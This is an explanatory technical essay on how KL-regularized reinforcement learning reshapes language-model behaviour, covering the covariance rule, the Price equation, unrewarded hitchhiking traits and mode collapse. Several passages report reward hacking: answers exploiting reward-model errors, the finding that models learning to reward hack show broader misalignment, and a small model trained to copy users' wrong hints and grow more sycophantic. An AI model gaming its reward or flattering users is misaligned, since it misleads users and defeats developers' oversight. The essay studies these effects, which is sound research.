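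Large language models can use everything they have already written, so their limits are much less crude. But Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checks, no standard token-by-token model can match the ideal target. He argues that when β is small, such a model does better by concentrating on a few passing answers than by keeping the original mix. This is one possible explanation for the loss of variety in real training runs.

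### Habits the model never had

Tilting can't add a behavior that the reference policy lacks. If no correct answer under the reference policy contains an apology, none will under the ideal posterior. Tilting also can't remove an answer entirely, since for any positive β, the ideal posterior gives some probability to every answer the reference policy could give, including wrong ones.

The limit in which the model gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, is an awkward target for direct training. Dymetman points out that the divergence of any ordinary language model from that limit is infinite, because the model gives wrong answers some small probability and the limit gives them none. The divergence from the limit to the model is finite, and methods that minimize it can aim at the limit directly.

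The theorem is most restrictive for rare habits. A strong tilt can make a very rare correct answer more likely than wrong ones, but it can't make a one-in-a-billion turn of phrase more common among correct answers. Correct answers all have the same multiplier, so the phrase still appears in one in a billion of them, however small β becomes.

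## Which features shift because they occur together with reward

A checker that doesn't score hedging can still make it rarer. In the arithmetic example, the hedging rate fell from 40% to 28.6%. For any feature and any reward, the exact size of the change follows from one covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together.

### The covariance rule

Let g(y) be a number that describes some feature of an answer y. It could be the answer's length in words, or it could be 1 for an answer with a hedge and 0 for an answer without one. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the answer's multiplier under the tilt, so that Z is the average of w over the reference policy's answers. The ideal posterior gives each answer w/Z times its old probability, so the new average of g is the reference policy's average of g·w, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives

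new average of g − old average of g = Cov(g, w) / Z

where Cov(g, w) is the average of g·w minus the product of the separate averages of g and w, all under the reference policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this rule as the first step in explaining why training can make models more flattering. (They write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their exponent is βr instead of r/β.)

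In the hedging example, correct answers have a multiplier of 9 and wrong ones a multiplier of 1. Hedged correct answers make up 10% of all answers and hedged wrong answers 30%, so the average of g·w is 0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.2. The product of the averages of g and w is 0.4 × 4.2 = 1.68. The covariance is therefore −0.48, and dividing by 4.2 gives −0.114, so hedging falls by 11.4 percentage points.

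The right-hand side depends only on the reference policy and the reward, so a developer could in principle calculate the change before training by sampling answers and scoring them. This is practical only if β is fairly large. With β = 0.01 and a pass/fail reward, each passing answer counts e¹⁰⁰ times as much as a failing one, so a sample with no passing answers is useless.

When β is large, w is close to 1 + r/β, and the rule simplifies to

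change in the average of g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

The covariance between hedging and correctness is 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.06. At β = 10, the approximation gives a 0.6-point fall in hedging, close to the exact figure of 0.61. At β = 0.455, it gives 13.2 points, which is too much, because the covariance changes as 1/β increases. Shapira and colleagues show that the average of g changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the policy at that point. In the example, this covariance starts at −0.06 and shrinks to −0.03 by the time accuracy reaches 85.7%. Once nearly every answer is correct, correctness hardly varies, so the covariance is close to zero and hedging levels off at 25%.

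The covariance must be computed separately for each prompt. In the earlier example, the model answers prompt A correctly 90% of the time and prompt B 10% of the time. If it hedges in 10% of its answers to A and 60% of its answers to B, whether right or wrong, pooling the two prompts gives a covariance of −0.1. At β = 1, the weak-pressure formula would then predict a 10-point fall in hedging. The true change is zero, because hedging is independent of correctness within each prompt and training doesn't change how often users send each prompt.

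### Conventions that are either present or absent

For a convention that an answer either contains or lacks, the rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (average of w with the convention / average of w without it)

In the example, hedged answers have an average multiplier of 3 and plain ones an average of 5. The odds of a hedge are therefore multiplied by 3/5 and fall from 2/3 to 2/5, which is again a probability of 28.6%. A convention such as hedging becomes more common if this ratio of averages is above one and less common if it is below one.

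Shapira and colleagues also write the change as a difference. If the convention's old share is p, its share changes by p(1 − p) times the gap between the two average multipliers, divided by Z. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at one quarter, when p is one half, and is close to zero when almost all or almost none of the answers contain the convention. The table shows how the share changes when the odds triple.

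| Share before | Share after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

Conditioning on reward can shift a feature only if answers vary in it. If 99% of answers thank the user, the share that do hardly changes when the other 1% become rarer or more common.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that when a model is confident of a fact whatever the user believes, it almost never agrees with a false belief about it, and that this "effectively eliminates" the growth of such agreement. Their conclusion is right for moderate pressure, but a low starting rate gives no lasting protection. If the odds triple five times, a convention that starts at 1% rises to 2.9%, 8.3%, 21%, 45% and finally 71%. An evaluator who saw only the first step might reasonably decide that nothing was happening.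 Small changes in a very common convention can also matter more than they seem to. If an assistant refuses 99% of dangerous requests and the odds of refusal fall by a factor of three, it still refuses 97%, but it answers almost three times as many as before.

### Length that earns nothing

Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt vary in quality and length, and both are normally distributed. We measure each in standard deviations from its average, so both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.5, the reward equals quality, and β = 1.

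The probability density of quality is proportional to exp(−q²/2). Multiplying it by exp(q) gives

exp(−q²/2 + q) = exp(1/2) · exp(−(q − 1)²/2)

which is a normal curve with mean 1 and the same width as before. Mean quality therefore rises by 1. Since the reward depends only on quality, the preservation theorem applies, and answers of any given quality are as long as they ever were. Their average length is 0.5q, so mean length rises by 0.5. If answers used to average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, they now average 230, and not one of the extra words earned anything.

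| Reward | Change in mean quality | Change in mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +1 | +0.5 |
| Quality + 0.2 × length | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Quality − 0.5 × length | +0.75 | 0 |

The tilt moves the means of a normal distribution but doesn't change its variances or correlations, so here the weak-pressure formula is exact at every β. If the reward also includes 0.2 per unit of length, the covariance of length with reward is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Quality also rises slightly more, because longer answers tend to be better.

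Suppose a reward model overvalues length by 0.2 per unit, and a developer corrects this by subtracting 0.2 per unit of length from the reward. The reward now equals quality, but mean length still increases by 0.5. To keep mean length unchanged, the developer has to make the reward inaccurate on purpose by subtracting another 0.5 per unit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) suggests a penalty of this form, which subtracts a multiple of the unwanted trait's score from the reward.

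The length penalty reduces the gain in quality from 1 to 0.75. Subtracting 0.5 per unit of length from the reward leaves the part of quality that length does not predict, which has a variance of 0.75. If quality and length have a correlation of ρ, holding length still leaves a gain of 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, the gain would be 0.19.

A vector version of the closeness result that Dymetman proves also applies here. Of all policies with mean quality up by 0.75 and mean length unchanged, the penalized one is closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. The developer can recover the full quality gain by keeping the penalty and lowering β to 0.75. The KL divergence is then 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the unpenalized policy, which has the same mean quality but longer outputs.

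### When stronger pressure reverses the direction

In the normal example, stronger pressure makes every shift larger and never reverses it. With other distributions the shift can reverse, as Shapira and colleagues show with a counterexample that has only three reward values. In a version of it, half of the reference policy's answers contain a joke. Answers without a joke always get a reward of 1. Answers with a joke get 0 nine times in ten, because most of the jokes aren't funny, and 5 otherwise.

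| 1/β | Average multiplier, no joke | Average multiplier, joke | Share with a joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 56.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 15.7 | 85.3% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 2,204 | 99.7% |

Answers with a joke earn 0.5 on average, half as much as the others, but one in ten earns 5 and the rest earn 0. As 1/β increases from 0, the share of answers with a joke falls until 1/β is about 0.16, then rises, and passes its starting point at about 0.30. Jokes are therefore still less common than in the pretrained model at 1/β = 0.2. At 1/β = 1 they are more common, because an answer that earns 5 has a multiplier of 148, enough for one good joke to outweigh nine bad ones. The jokes that earn 5 then make up 94% of all jokes, up from 10%. This shift is desirable if they earn 5 because readers enjoy them, but if the reward model scores them highly by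 mistake, conditioning makes answers that exploit the error more common.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a feature increases under sufficiently weak pressure if its average covariance with the reward is positive, but their theorem gives no general threshold for that pressure. Under strong pressure, the outcome depends on how often the feature occurs among the highest-reward answers, which is harder to estimate because those answers are rare.

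Repeated training can cross the turning point without anyone changing β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence as Song and Zhu between k ideal rounds at β and one round at β/k. Five rounds at 1/β = 0.2 take the share of jokes to 49%, 52%, 61%, 74% and 85%. A developer who checked after the first round would have seen a slight decline and might have stopped checking. The equivalence may not fully describe real runs. In the *Gradient Regularization* experiments, it held for the reward model's scores, but resetting the reference led to significantly higher true reward than lowering β.

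Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, can also reverse direction as N grows. Shapira and colleagues show that, assuming no ties, its multiplier is N · U^(N−1), where U is the proportion of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. The multiplier therefore depends on an answer's rank rather than the size of its reward. In the joke example, a direct calculation shows that only 23% of the chosen answers contain a joke when N = 4, because four answers nearly always include something better than a bad joke but seldom include a good joke. The share is back above half at N = 14 and reaches 96% at N = 64.

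### Direct and indirect selection

Breeders have long known that selecting for one trait changes others. Soubki and colleagues give the example of the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) gave biologists a way to measure such side effects in the wild. Direct selection is the part of a trait's change that comes from its own effect on survival or reproduction, and indirect selection is the part that comes from its correlation with other traits. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2001) shows that a trait's total change within a generation is its covariance with relative fitness (an individual's fitness divided by the population's average).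 This is the covariance rule, with w/Z as relative fitness.

Regressing relative fitness on all the measured traits at once separates the two parts. Each trait's coefficient, called its selection gradient, estimates the effect of that trait with the others held constant. A trait's total change is its own gradient times its variance, plus, for each other trait, that trait's gradient times its covariance with the first. In the normal example with a reward of quality + 0.2 × length, length rises by 0.7, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.5 is indirect.

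Direct and indirect selection on a trait can act in opposite directions. Arnold collected 94 bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive and 55 dead. With the other measurements held constant, a larger thorax improved survival, with a gradient of 0.58 in standardized units. Yet the survivors' thoraxes were, if anything, slightly smaller. Thorax size had a correlation of 0.71 with wing length, and longer wings strongly reduced survival, with a gradient of −0.74. The indirect effect through wing length was therefore 0.71 × −0.74 = −0.53, which cancels most of the direct benefit, and two other body measurements account for the rest. A biologist who looked only at the total effect would have concluded that thorax size didn't affect survival.

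CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* describes a case closer to response length growing without being rewarded. A drought in 1977 killed most of the medium ground finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. Survivors had larger beaks in every dimension, but a regression showed direct selection mainly for heavier birds and deeper beaks. Beak length may have increased only because it was correlated with those traits. Independent evidence supported direct selection for depth, since birds with deeper beaks could crack the larger seeds that remained.

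A regression can only assign effects to traits that someone measured. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare it with estimating a trait's total covariance with fitness, which doesn't require measuring every relevant trait but cannot separate direct from indirect selection. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* warns that the regression's results depend heavily on which traits are included. If the analysis in the normal example left out quality, it would attribute the whole effect to length, and training would appear to reward length.

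### Why a convention and reward go together

There are at least three reasons why a convention might be more common among high-scoring answers, and they call for different responses.

The simplest reason a convention shifts is that the reward itself favors it. A reward model trained on the preferences of people who like compliments may score an answer higher when it includes one. If this is a fault, it lies in the reward, and the developer can collect better comparisons or subtract the extra score.

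The convention and quality can also share a cause. Answers that consider more cases may be right more often, and they are also longer. Soubki and colleagues simulated this structure with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave every answer a random quality, which determined its chance of reward. They also gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward but was more common among high-quality answers in some runs and among low-quality answers in others. After training with GRPO, the trait had become more common in the first group of runs and less common in the second, although the reward function was the same in every run. They call such traits hitchhikers and show that the covariance for a single training step is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

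Correcting the reward won't help in that case, because nothing is wrong with it. The developer can accept the longer answers, weaken the tilt toward reward, or penalize length and give up some quality. The developer can also change the reference policy, for example by first fine-tuning it on answers that are both thorough and short, which weakens the correlation between thoroughness and length before the tilt is applied.

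The remaining possibility is that the convention is typical of a kind of author or text that tends to score well. A pretrained model has learned from many kinds of writers, and its answers to one prompt may resemble several of them. Suppose 20% of its answers to a mathematics question read like a textbook and 80% like a forum post. Textbook-style answers are correct 80% of the time and use "we" 90% of the time, as in "we now divide both sides by two". Forum-style answers are correct 30% of the time and use "we" 10% of the time. Within each style, answers that use "we" are correct as often as answers that don't.

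If correct answers have a multiplier of 9, accuracy rises from 40% to 85.7%, as in the hedging example. The share of answers in the textbook style rises from 20% to 35%, and the share that use "we" rises from 26% to 38%. Other habits of textbook authors would also become more common, including ones that no one measured.

The kind of text is also a shared cause. The difference in practice is that considering more cases takes more words, while saying "we" doesn't help make an answer correct. A penalty that holds "we" at 26% also pushes the model away from the textbook style, and accuracy drops to 84.0%. Fine-tuning the reference policy beforehand so that both styles use "we" 26% of the time keeps the word at that rate, and accuracy still reaches 85.7%.

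The covariance rule can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on how the convention and the reward vary together among the reference policy's answers. In the normal example, length rises by 0.7 if the reward includes 0.2 per unit of length and length's correlation with quality is 0.5. It rises by the same amount if the reward has no length term and the correlation is 0.7, or if the reward includes 0.7 per unit of length and the correlation is zero.

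Biologists have the same difficulty. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, points out that males in good condition might both grow long tails and attract more mates, in which case tail length would correlate with mating success without causing it. Soubki and colleagues use the long-tailed widowbird, an African species, as an example of a trait that spreads this way. The bird is a poor example, because Malte Andersson tested this in 1982 by cutting some males' tail feathers and gluing them onto others, and Svensson reports that longer tails did increase mating success. Soubki and colleagues mention this result but maintain that an artificially longer tail would not lead to more surviving descendants.

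An experiment like Andersson's is much easier to run on a reward model, since one can edit an answer and score it again. The edit has to change only the feature in question, which is hard to do. *RATE* (2024) describes a test in which a language model rewrites texts that begin with a vowel so that they no longer do. One text's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but the rewrite had also fixed the typos. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the result to restore the initial vowel, and compares the two rewrites. Both scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect on this text's score.

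Rewriting answers shows whether a feature itself raises the reward. To find out whether the feature correlates with reward because it is typical of a certain kind of text, a developer could compare answers within one style and see whether the correlation disappears. Svensson describes biologists doing something similar when they add an animal's condition to the regression.

Neither test rules out that a feature helps to produce a good answer. Svensson describes cases in which body measurements affect fitness only through performance, such as how fast an animal feeds. Writing out the steps can play the same role in arithmetic. Deleting the steps from a finished answer doesn't change the checker's verdict, but a model that writes them out may be more likely to reach the right number. A developer who assumed the steps were only a habit of textbook authors and trained the model to omit them could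 make its answers worse.

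## Whether actual training behaves like the ideal formula

The ideal posterior is the exact solution to an optimization problem, but a training run takes a limited number of noisy steps toward a solution. The preservation theorem reliably describes the finished model only if the run ends near the optimum, the objective includes a working KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy, and training on one prompt doesn't change the answers to other prompts. Each of these conditions has failed in published experiments.

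### Ending near the optimum

In small simulations, the formula predicts the results of training well. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trained a policy that chose among 100 possible outputs, with two peaks in the reward. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference policy. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the higher-reward peak should become more likely than the other when β falls below the reward gap divided by the gap in log probability, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In training, the lower-reward peak was still more likely at β = 0.15, and the higher-reward peak was more likely at β = 0.10.

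A language model has a harder search, and the objective gives it little reason to finish. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states exactly how much a policy loses by missing the target:

best possible J − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ πᵦ)

If β is small, a policy can be far from the ideal posterior and still score almost as well. In the earlier example with three answers (wrong, right with a hedge, and right but flat), the ideal posterior at β = 0.01 gives almost only right answers, with three hedged for every flat one. A policy that always gives the hedged answer scores 0.003 below that optimum, and one that always gives the flat one scores 0.014 below it. The measured accuracy of a batch of 256 answers has a sampling error of about 0.019 when true accuracy is 90%, so a convention such as hedging could disappear or become universal without visibly changing the training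 curve.

GX-Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The ideal posterior keeps the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s at every β. However, in all except one of the ordinary KL-penalized runs, the model ended up giving only one number. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. The runs that settled on 2 are the clearest departure from the formula, because the ideal posterior never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely.

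The paper's title attributes such results to the objective, which is partly right under the paper's definition of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a target that preserves a 99-to-1 ratio between two high-reward answers counts as collapsed. The objective explains why training doesn't even out a lopsided ratio, but not why runs with the same reference policy and reward settled on different numbers.

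Small samples are a likelier explanation. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, confirm that under the ideal objective no correct answer becomes less probable. Training code, however, draws only a few answers to each prompt, often eight. They show that the policy that best fits one such batch multiplies each answer's probability by

exp(N · A / (βG))

and renormalizes. G is the number of answers in the batch, N is how many times this answer appears among them, and A is its advantage, meaning how far its reward is above or below the batch average, measured in standard deviations of the batch's rewards. A correct answer that the batch happens to miss has N = 0, so its multiplier is 1, and it loses probability if the sampled correct answers gain enough.

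Suppose the model now gives the hedged right answer 60% of the time, the flat right answer 20% and the wrong answer 20%. About one batch of eight in six contains no flat answer. If such a batch has six hedged answers and two wrong ones, and β = 1, its best-fitting policy gives the hedged answer 74% of the time and the flat one 16%. The ratio goes from 3 to about 4.6, although both answers are correct. (A real gradient step goes only part of the way.)

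Other batches contain too many flat answers and push the ratio back. But as an answer becomes rarer, the model samples it less often, so it has fewer chances to recover. Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a single input, a fixed list of four numbers that stood for a Persian cat, and accepted both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct labels. Every run ended on a single label, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger batches delayed this outcome but did not prevent it. Biologists call a similar process in small populations genetic drift. If drift removes a convention from a language model, the reward does not predict which way the model will shift, and repeating the run with another random seed may give the opposite result.

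In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five recipes: GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with a KL penalty or another divergence penalty. In all five, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly late in training. With β and the reference fixed, the target stays the same, so it is hard to see how a run approaching it could produce such a drop.

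Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to concentration on one strategy, meaning a group of answers whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together during updates. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration if one strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. That theorem is a case of exponential tilting with unequal rewards. It doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards, whose original proportions the tilt would preserve.

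### Variety lost and variety restored

Some losses of variety are consistent with the formula. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which some valid routes had 11 nodes and others 15. The model trained with GRPO and a KL penalty explored relatively few kinds of route. But if attempts at short routes succeed more often, the ideal posterior also shifts toward short routes, by the covariance rule. A loss of variety counts against preservation only if the mix changes among correct answers to the same prompt.

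Variety also doesn't always fall by much. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat requests with a learned reward model. GRPO raised its average reward from 10.9 to 14.8, while the estimated number of distinct ideas in ten answers to a prompt went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error. The loss of variety may be unusually large in the 1-or-2 task because the model has only two acceptable answers.

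Methods that restore variety do not necessarily restore the conventions of the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of rare good answers until all good answers are equally probable under the target. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with this change gave the two numbers almost equally often. In the three-answer example, it would change the ratio of hedged to flat right answers from 3:1 to 1:1. Kruszewski and colleagues instead target the original model with its wrong answers filtered out, which is better suited to preserving those conventions.

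### Training without the penalty

In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert notes that developers who use automatic checks regularize differently from those who train on human preferences. Some leave out the KL penalty, so the training algorithm determines what happens to equally rewarded answers.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a simple case. The policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible answer, and training follows the gradient of average reward. The ratio of any two answers i and j then changes at the rate

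d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, here just its reward minus the policy's average reward. If two answers are equally good, their advantages are equal, but the more common one still gains on the other because its advantage has a larger multiplier. The gain makes it more common still, and the gap widens faster.

Applying this equation to the three-answer example gives the following ratios of hedged to flat right answers:

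| Accuracy | Ideal posterior | Reward-only gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 3 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 99% | 3 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 3 to 1 | 74 to 1 |

Much of the change comes after the model has nearly stopped making mistakes. Training from 99% to 99.9% accuracy raises reward by less than a percentage point but makes flat answers about a third as common.

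Unlike drift from small batches, which can favor either answer, this effect always favors the one that is already more common. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train an agent in a simulated two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, and the agent settled on one of them. To correct for this, they divide each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs. Like the remedy of GX-Chen and colleagues, this makes equally rewarded answers equally common rather than preserving their original ratio.

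Whether collapse happens depends on the optimization algorithm and the KL penalty, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as inevitable regardless of either. An algorithm that adds each answer's advantage directly to its log probability, as the natural policy gradient does in the simple case, leaves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back, and in the simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, GRPO kept both rewarded regions at every positive β. The equation also treats an answer as a single choice, while a language model chooses many tokens in sequence, so the equation probably fits best where a convention depends on one early token, such as whether to open with "I think".

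### Miscoded penalties and moving references

Training code may not optimize the KL-penalized objective as written. Computing the KL divergence over all possible answers is impractical, so the code estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be correct on average while its gradient is wrong.

The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is the log ratio log(π(y)/π₀(y)), whose average over answers sampled from π is exactly the KL divergence. If a programmer adds β times this log ratio to the training loss and differentiates with the sampled answers held fixed, its average gradient is zero, so even a setting of β = 0.1 applies no penalty on average. Subtracting β times the log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and found that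 training was unstable at several values of β with the log ratio in the loss, but stable with it in the reward. Versions with correct gradients also led to better performance, including on science questions outside the training task.

GRPO's usual penalty has a different error. For answers of one token, its average gradient is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the ideal policy for the swapped penalty:

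π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example where a right answer had a multiplier of 9 and accuracy rose from 40% to 85.7%, the swapped penalty with the same β takes accuracy to only 77.9%. But the multiplier still depends only on reward, so a quarter of right answers and half of wrong ones still contain a hedge. For single tokens, then, this error changes how far the policy moves and leaves the preservation theorem intact. The equivalence isn't exact for longer answers.

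Other recipes keep a penalty but change the policy it is measured against. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, 2026) updates the reference policy repeatedly during training, so the tilts multiply, as in the repeated rounds described earlier. In the earlier example of a reward model that slightly favors plain answers, one ideal round multiplied the ratio of plain to hedged right answers by 1.25. Ten rounds, with the reference reset after each, multiply it by 9 and reduce the hedged share of right answers from 25% to 3.6%.

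If hedged and unhedged right answers earn exactly equal rewards, ideal rounds of training would preserve their proportions through any number of resets. Real rounds also carry their errors into the next reference model. If drift reduces the hedged share of right answers from 25% to 5% before a reset, moving back toward 25% afterwards increases the penalty. A developer who measures divergence only from the latest reference won't see this loss, so the developer has to compare the trained model with the original one.

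### The Price equation

All three conditions can fail, so a rule that requires none of them is useful. Soubki and colleagues use a 1970 rule from the biologist George Price that describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

Let s(y) be the score of answer y on some trait, such as hedging. Compare a model just before and just after a training step, and let ω(y) be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The new probabilities sum to one, so the average of ω under the old model is 1. The same subtraction that gave the covariance rule then gives

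change in average s = average of ω·s − (average of ω) · (average of s) = Cov(ω, s)

The score of a given answer can also change during the step, by an amount Δs. The full *Price equation* adds a term for this:

change in average s = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω·Δs

Biologists call the first term selection, which is the change that comes from some individuals leaving more offspring than others. They call the second transmission, which is the change that comes from offspring differing from their parents. Transmission is zero for a property of the text, such as whether a sentence contains a hedge, because the same sentence has that property whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission can differ from zero for a property of the network's internals, since training may change how the network represents the same sentence.

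The covariance rule is the special case of the Price equation in which ω equals the ideal multiplier w/Z. The Price equation uses the probability changes that actually occurred, so it holds for any algorithm, with or without a penalty, at any point in training. But nobody can calculate ω until the step is over, so the equation can't forecast a run.

Soubki and colleagues sampled answers from one saved version of a model, computed the probability of the same answers under the next version, and compared the resulting covariance with the change they measured in fresh samples. The two agreed closely, as they must if the sampling is adequate. The agreement shows that a developer can measure selection in a real language model with a manageable number of samples. The evidence about training comes from which traits changed and in which direction.

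### Features that started out correlated with reward

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. They followed features inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some text.

Before training, they measured how each feature's activity correlated with correctness and chose 15 of the 32,768 features to follow. Five had the highest positive correlations (about 0.25 to 0.27), five had the most negative (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five controls had correlations near zero. They read the features from one layer and trained only later layers, so training couldn't change an answer's score and the transmission term was zero.

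Over 20 updates and three random seeds, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. The controls stayed near their starting levels overall, though some moved temporarily. The estimated step-to-step changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.98.

These directions match the covariance rule's predictions, even though the run was far from the ideal posterior. With the run's β of 0.02, the ideal posterior multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵⁰, which 20 updates can't do. The run also used GRPO's usual penalty, which has the gradient error that Shah and colleagues describe. The sign of the initial covariance seems to predict the direction of change well before a run converges, at least for features chosen for their unusually strong correlations.

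The sizes of the changes fit the ideal tilt less well. The features levelled off after about three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. Under the ideal tilt, a feature levels off once correctness hardly varies, which hadn't happened yet. The scoring method may explain this. Each prompt consisted of worked examples followed by a new question, and the checker read the last number labelled as an answer. A base model may answer the question and then invent and answer another, and the checker would then read the wrong number. Learning to stop after the first answer would quickly remove both these errors and any features typical of the extra text. This explanation is a guess, because Soubki and colleagues didn't identify what the features represent.

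### Learning to copy wrong hints

In the other language-model experiment, training departed much further from the ideal posterior. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included a user's hint, such as "My guess is B". The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. In separate runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control run had no hints. Each run had 100 updates with no KL penalty, and they ran every condition with three seeds.

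They then tested the models on 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named another wrong option. The measure is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. The final effect was close to zero for models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. The Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes in every condition.

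On a prompt with a wrong hint, the ideal posterior would instead make copying the hint less common. Suppose a model copies the wrong hint 40% of the time, answers correctly 30% of the time and picks another wrong option 30% of the time. If right answers have a multiplier of 9, copying falls to 12% and accuracy rises to 79%. For any positive β, the tilt makes an answer that earns 0 less common as long as some other answer earns 1. The missing penalty doesn't explain the result either, since rewarding only correct answers doesn't favor copying on such a prompt.

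The explanation has to involve the parameters that all prompts share. Suppose a model starts by picking among four options at random. On a prompt with a right hint, copying the hint is the same as being correct, so its covariance with reward is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.19. On a prompt with a wrong hint, copying never earns a reward, so the covariance is −0.25 × 0.25, or about −0.06. Under the ideal posterior, each prompt changes according to its own covariance, so copying rises where hints are right and falls where they are wrong. A network that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart has to change copying on both together, in the direction given by the average covariance over prompts.

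That average is zero if a quarter of the hints are right, positive if more are and negative if fewer are. The experiment fits this pattern, with heavy copying at 50% and above and almost none at 25%. Soubki and colleagues used a very small model and limited answers to 16 tokens, which leaves little room for calculation. Their result shows that shared parameters can spread a behavior to prompts where it always fails, but the effect may be much weaker in models that can solve the sums and so recognize wrong hints.

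The test questions also weren't part of training. The ideal formula gives no reason to expect a change on such prompts, because the objective contains no reward for them and the penalty favors the original answers. The Price equation still applies because it requires only the two models' probabilities.

### Effects beyond the training task

A change learned on one prompt spreads more to similar prompts. After training their classifier only on the Persian input, Fan and colleagues tested it on another list of four numbers, which stood for a Siamese cat. The probability of the label "Siamese" fell, and it fell faster when they made the two lists more alike. Larger batches made this drop worse, although they had slowed the loss of variety on the training prompt. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to updates that strengthen an answer not only on the training prompt but also on similar prompts,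 where it competes with answers that the batch didn't contain. Their supporting theorem assumes that training on closely related prompts changes the parameters in compatible directions. It isn't yet known how well this assumption holds for the many kinds of prompt a large language model receives.

Spillover can also reach different kinds of behavior. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that models that learned to reward hack, or earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, also showed broader undesirable behavior that wasn't part of the training task. Soubki and colleagues cite this paper and suggest that their own account of unrewarded traits may explain some such cases. They didn't test this in their own experiments, and in two of their five hint conditions the copying habit didn't develop.

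A common reply to these worries is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than other training does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Supervised fine-tuning has to make those answers probable even if the model would rarely have written them, which can take probability away from things it could already do. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so it can increase reward by building on something it already does and leave its other abilities intact.

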